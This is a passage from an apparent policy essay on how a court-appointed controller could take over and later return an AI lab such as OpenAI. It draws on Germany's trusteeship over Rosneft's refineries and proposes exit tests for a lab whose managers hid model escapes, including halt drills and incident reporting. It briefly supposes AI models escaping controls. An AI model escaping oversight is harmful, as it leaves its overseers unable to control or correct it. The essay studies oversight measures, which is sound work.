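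During a takeover, the judge could name one person who may halt a training run and one who may approve changes to what a model refuses to do. The controller would publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more revealing than the number of stops. If the government invoked national security, the content of a decision could stay secret, but the public would still learn that the decision had been made.

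The rules for the power to stop are stricter. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. The lab would have a fast appeal. The supervisor would have to publish every override with a name and a reason, and record decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

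Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these measures. A supervisor depends on the lab for information and often for expertise, and a published list of who holds which power also shows outsiders whom to pressure. The theories they draw on do not prove that the measures would work, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They also say little about what happens if the government and the controller want the same improper thing. The lab's staff are probably the best protection in that case. A court order could let any employee report an improper instruction directly to the judge and forbid the controller from punishing anyone who did.

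### Rosneft's German refineries

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state oil company Rosneft controlled nearly 12 per cent of Germany's refining capacity through two German companies. Together they owned 54 per cent of the PCK refinery at Schwedt, which supplies most of the fuel for Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg.

According to the German economy ministry's order (BMWK, *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes*, 2022), by September 2022 several large IT and payment firms had stopped working with Rosneft's two German companies or were about to. The companies' auditor had refused to check their accounts, and staff were starting to leave. The ministry transferred all the owners' votes to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of electricity and gas networks, which could then instruct or dismiss the managers. Rosneft kept its shares. It had no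 hearing beforehand but could sue afterwards, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in March 2023.

This is very close to taking the OpenAI Foundation's votes while leaving its shares alone. The ministry considered a trusteeship over the refinery's own company instead, but decided this would not protect Rosneft's other German holdings. The ministry also wanted PCK to stop using Russian oil and did not expect a Russian owner to accept that.

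The PCK refinery kept running. It replaced Russian crude with oil from Kazakhstan in early 2023. Russia stopped that oil from crossing its territory in May 2026, and PCK brought in more oil through the ports of Rostock and Gdańsk. In late October the refinery was using about 86 per cent of its capacity, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Staatskanzlei*. The figure was about 90 per cent in wallstreet-online's *Raffinerie PCK sucht Ausweg nach Stopp von kasachischem Öl*, published as the Kazakh supply ended.

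A lab could not count on the same result, because the German trusteeship reassured people who were leaving because of the old owner. Suppliers and staff at a healthy lab would have no such reason to welcome a controller. Some of the reassurance also wore off at PCK. According to Boursorama's *Allemagne* (2026), the head of its works council said Microsoft and Honeywell had announced their withdrawal because they feared American sanctions on Rosneft.

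The trustee's letter to banks and suppliers is still worth copying. In Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), the regulator's president told them that the owners could no longer give instructions, that the companies were paying their bills, and that Germany wanted them to continue business as usual.

Germany has had much less success in ending the arrangement. The *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* limited a trusteeship to six months, but the ministry could renew it for up to six more whenever the original grounds persisted, and did so six times. UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets* (2026) reported that each renewal revived doubts about the refinery's future. In February 2026 the ministry used a different law to remove the end date. The trusteeship now lasts until the EU lifts its ban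 on doing business with the companies.

The change helped Germany win exemptions from American and British sanctions that would otherwise have paralysed the refinery, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PCK-Raffinerie Schwedt* (2026). But the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, admitted that many legal questions remained open. Rosneft sued over the open-ended order, and the lawsuit was on hold by late October, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

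Nobody has settled who should own the refinery. Reiche has ruled out nationalising it, and Germany fears Russian reprisals if it expropriates Rosneft. The European Commission has refused to approve €400 million of public money for the refinery's supply system because Rosneft is still the majority owner. Shell has wanted to sell its 37.5 per cent for years, but talks with the Polish company Unimot ended without a deal, according to trend's *Shell beendete Gespräche mit Unimot über Schwedt-Anteil* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Ex-Chelsea-Boss kauft Russlands Öl-Imperium* described Rosneft's German business as still under federal trusteeship on 28 November.

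Germany's other energy trusteeship, over Gazprom Germania, ran only from April to December 2022, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management*. It ended quickly because the government became the owner, which would not be an option for a state that wanted to leave a lab's ownership unchanged.

### Four ways out

The old board could return. This would make sense if an appeal court found the takeover unlawful, and that possibility is one reason for a controller to avoid irreversible decisions. Bringing the directors back would be hard to justify if they had hidden dangerous incidents. In the Bishop Estate case, none of the trustees came back.

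At OpenAI, a takeover would most likely end with a new permanent board. The Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues and successors, so the controller's first appointments could shape the board for decades. The judge could reduce the controller's influence by asking others to nominate candidates and by making the controller ineligible for a seat.

Selling the Foundation's controlling stake would raise a lot of money for charity but would end nonprofit control of OpenAI. It would also be slow, and the judge would have to decide whether the lab's former leaders could bid. Dissolving the Foundation would only pass its shares to another charity, so somebody would still have to choose that charity's board.

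### A proposal for ending control of a lab

Germany tied the end of its trusteeship to EU sanctions, which the oil companies cannot lift. A lab should instead be able to meet the conditions for ending a takeover through its own work. The tests below are a proposal for a lab whose managers hid escapes from its parent board. No court or statute uses them, and the numbers are judgement calls.

1. Outside evaluators have tested the repair for every serious escape the company knows about, and each repair works.
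2. In ten unannounced drills over 90 days, staff halt a training run within 30 minutes of a serious alert at least nine times.
3. For 90 days, the company sends every serious incident report to the parent's safety committee within 24 hours, and an outside auditor finds none missing.
4. The parent employs at least five technical staff who have never worked for the operating company.
5. A new parent board, most of whose members have no seat at the operating company, has worked alongside the controller for 60 days.

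The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's own rule for its most serious alerts.

A cooperative lab could meet all five conditions within a 180-day term, because the tests can run at the same time. The lab should be able to ask for a hearing as soon as it thinks it has passed, since a controller who wants to keep the job may be slow to report that it has. To extend the term past 180 days, the state would have to prove that a condition was still unmet. After two years, the judge would have to hand the lab to a permanent board or approve another way to end the takeover.

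Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate any published measure once it matters. A lab could pass the drills by classifying fewer alerts as serious, so the outside evaluators would have to define which alerts count as serious. Managers who disliked the controller could also try to wait out the two-year limit, though he could replace them before then. If the lab's models were still dangerous when the time ran out, the state would need an order to withdraw the models, regardless of who sat on the board.
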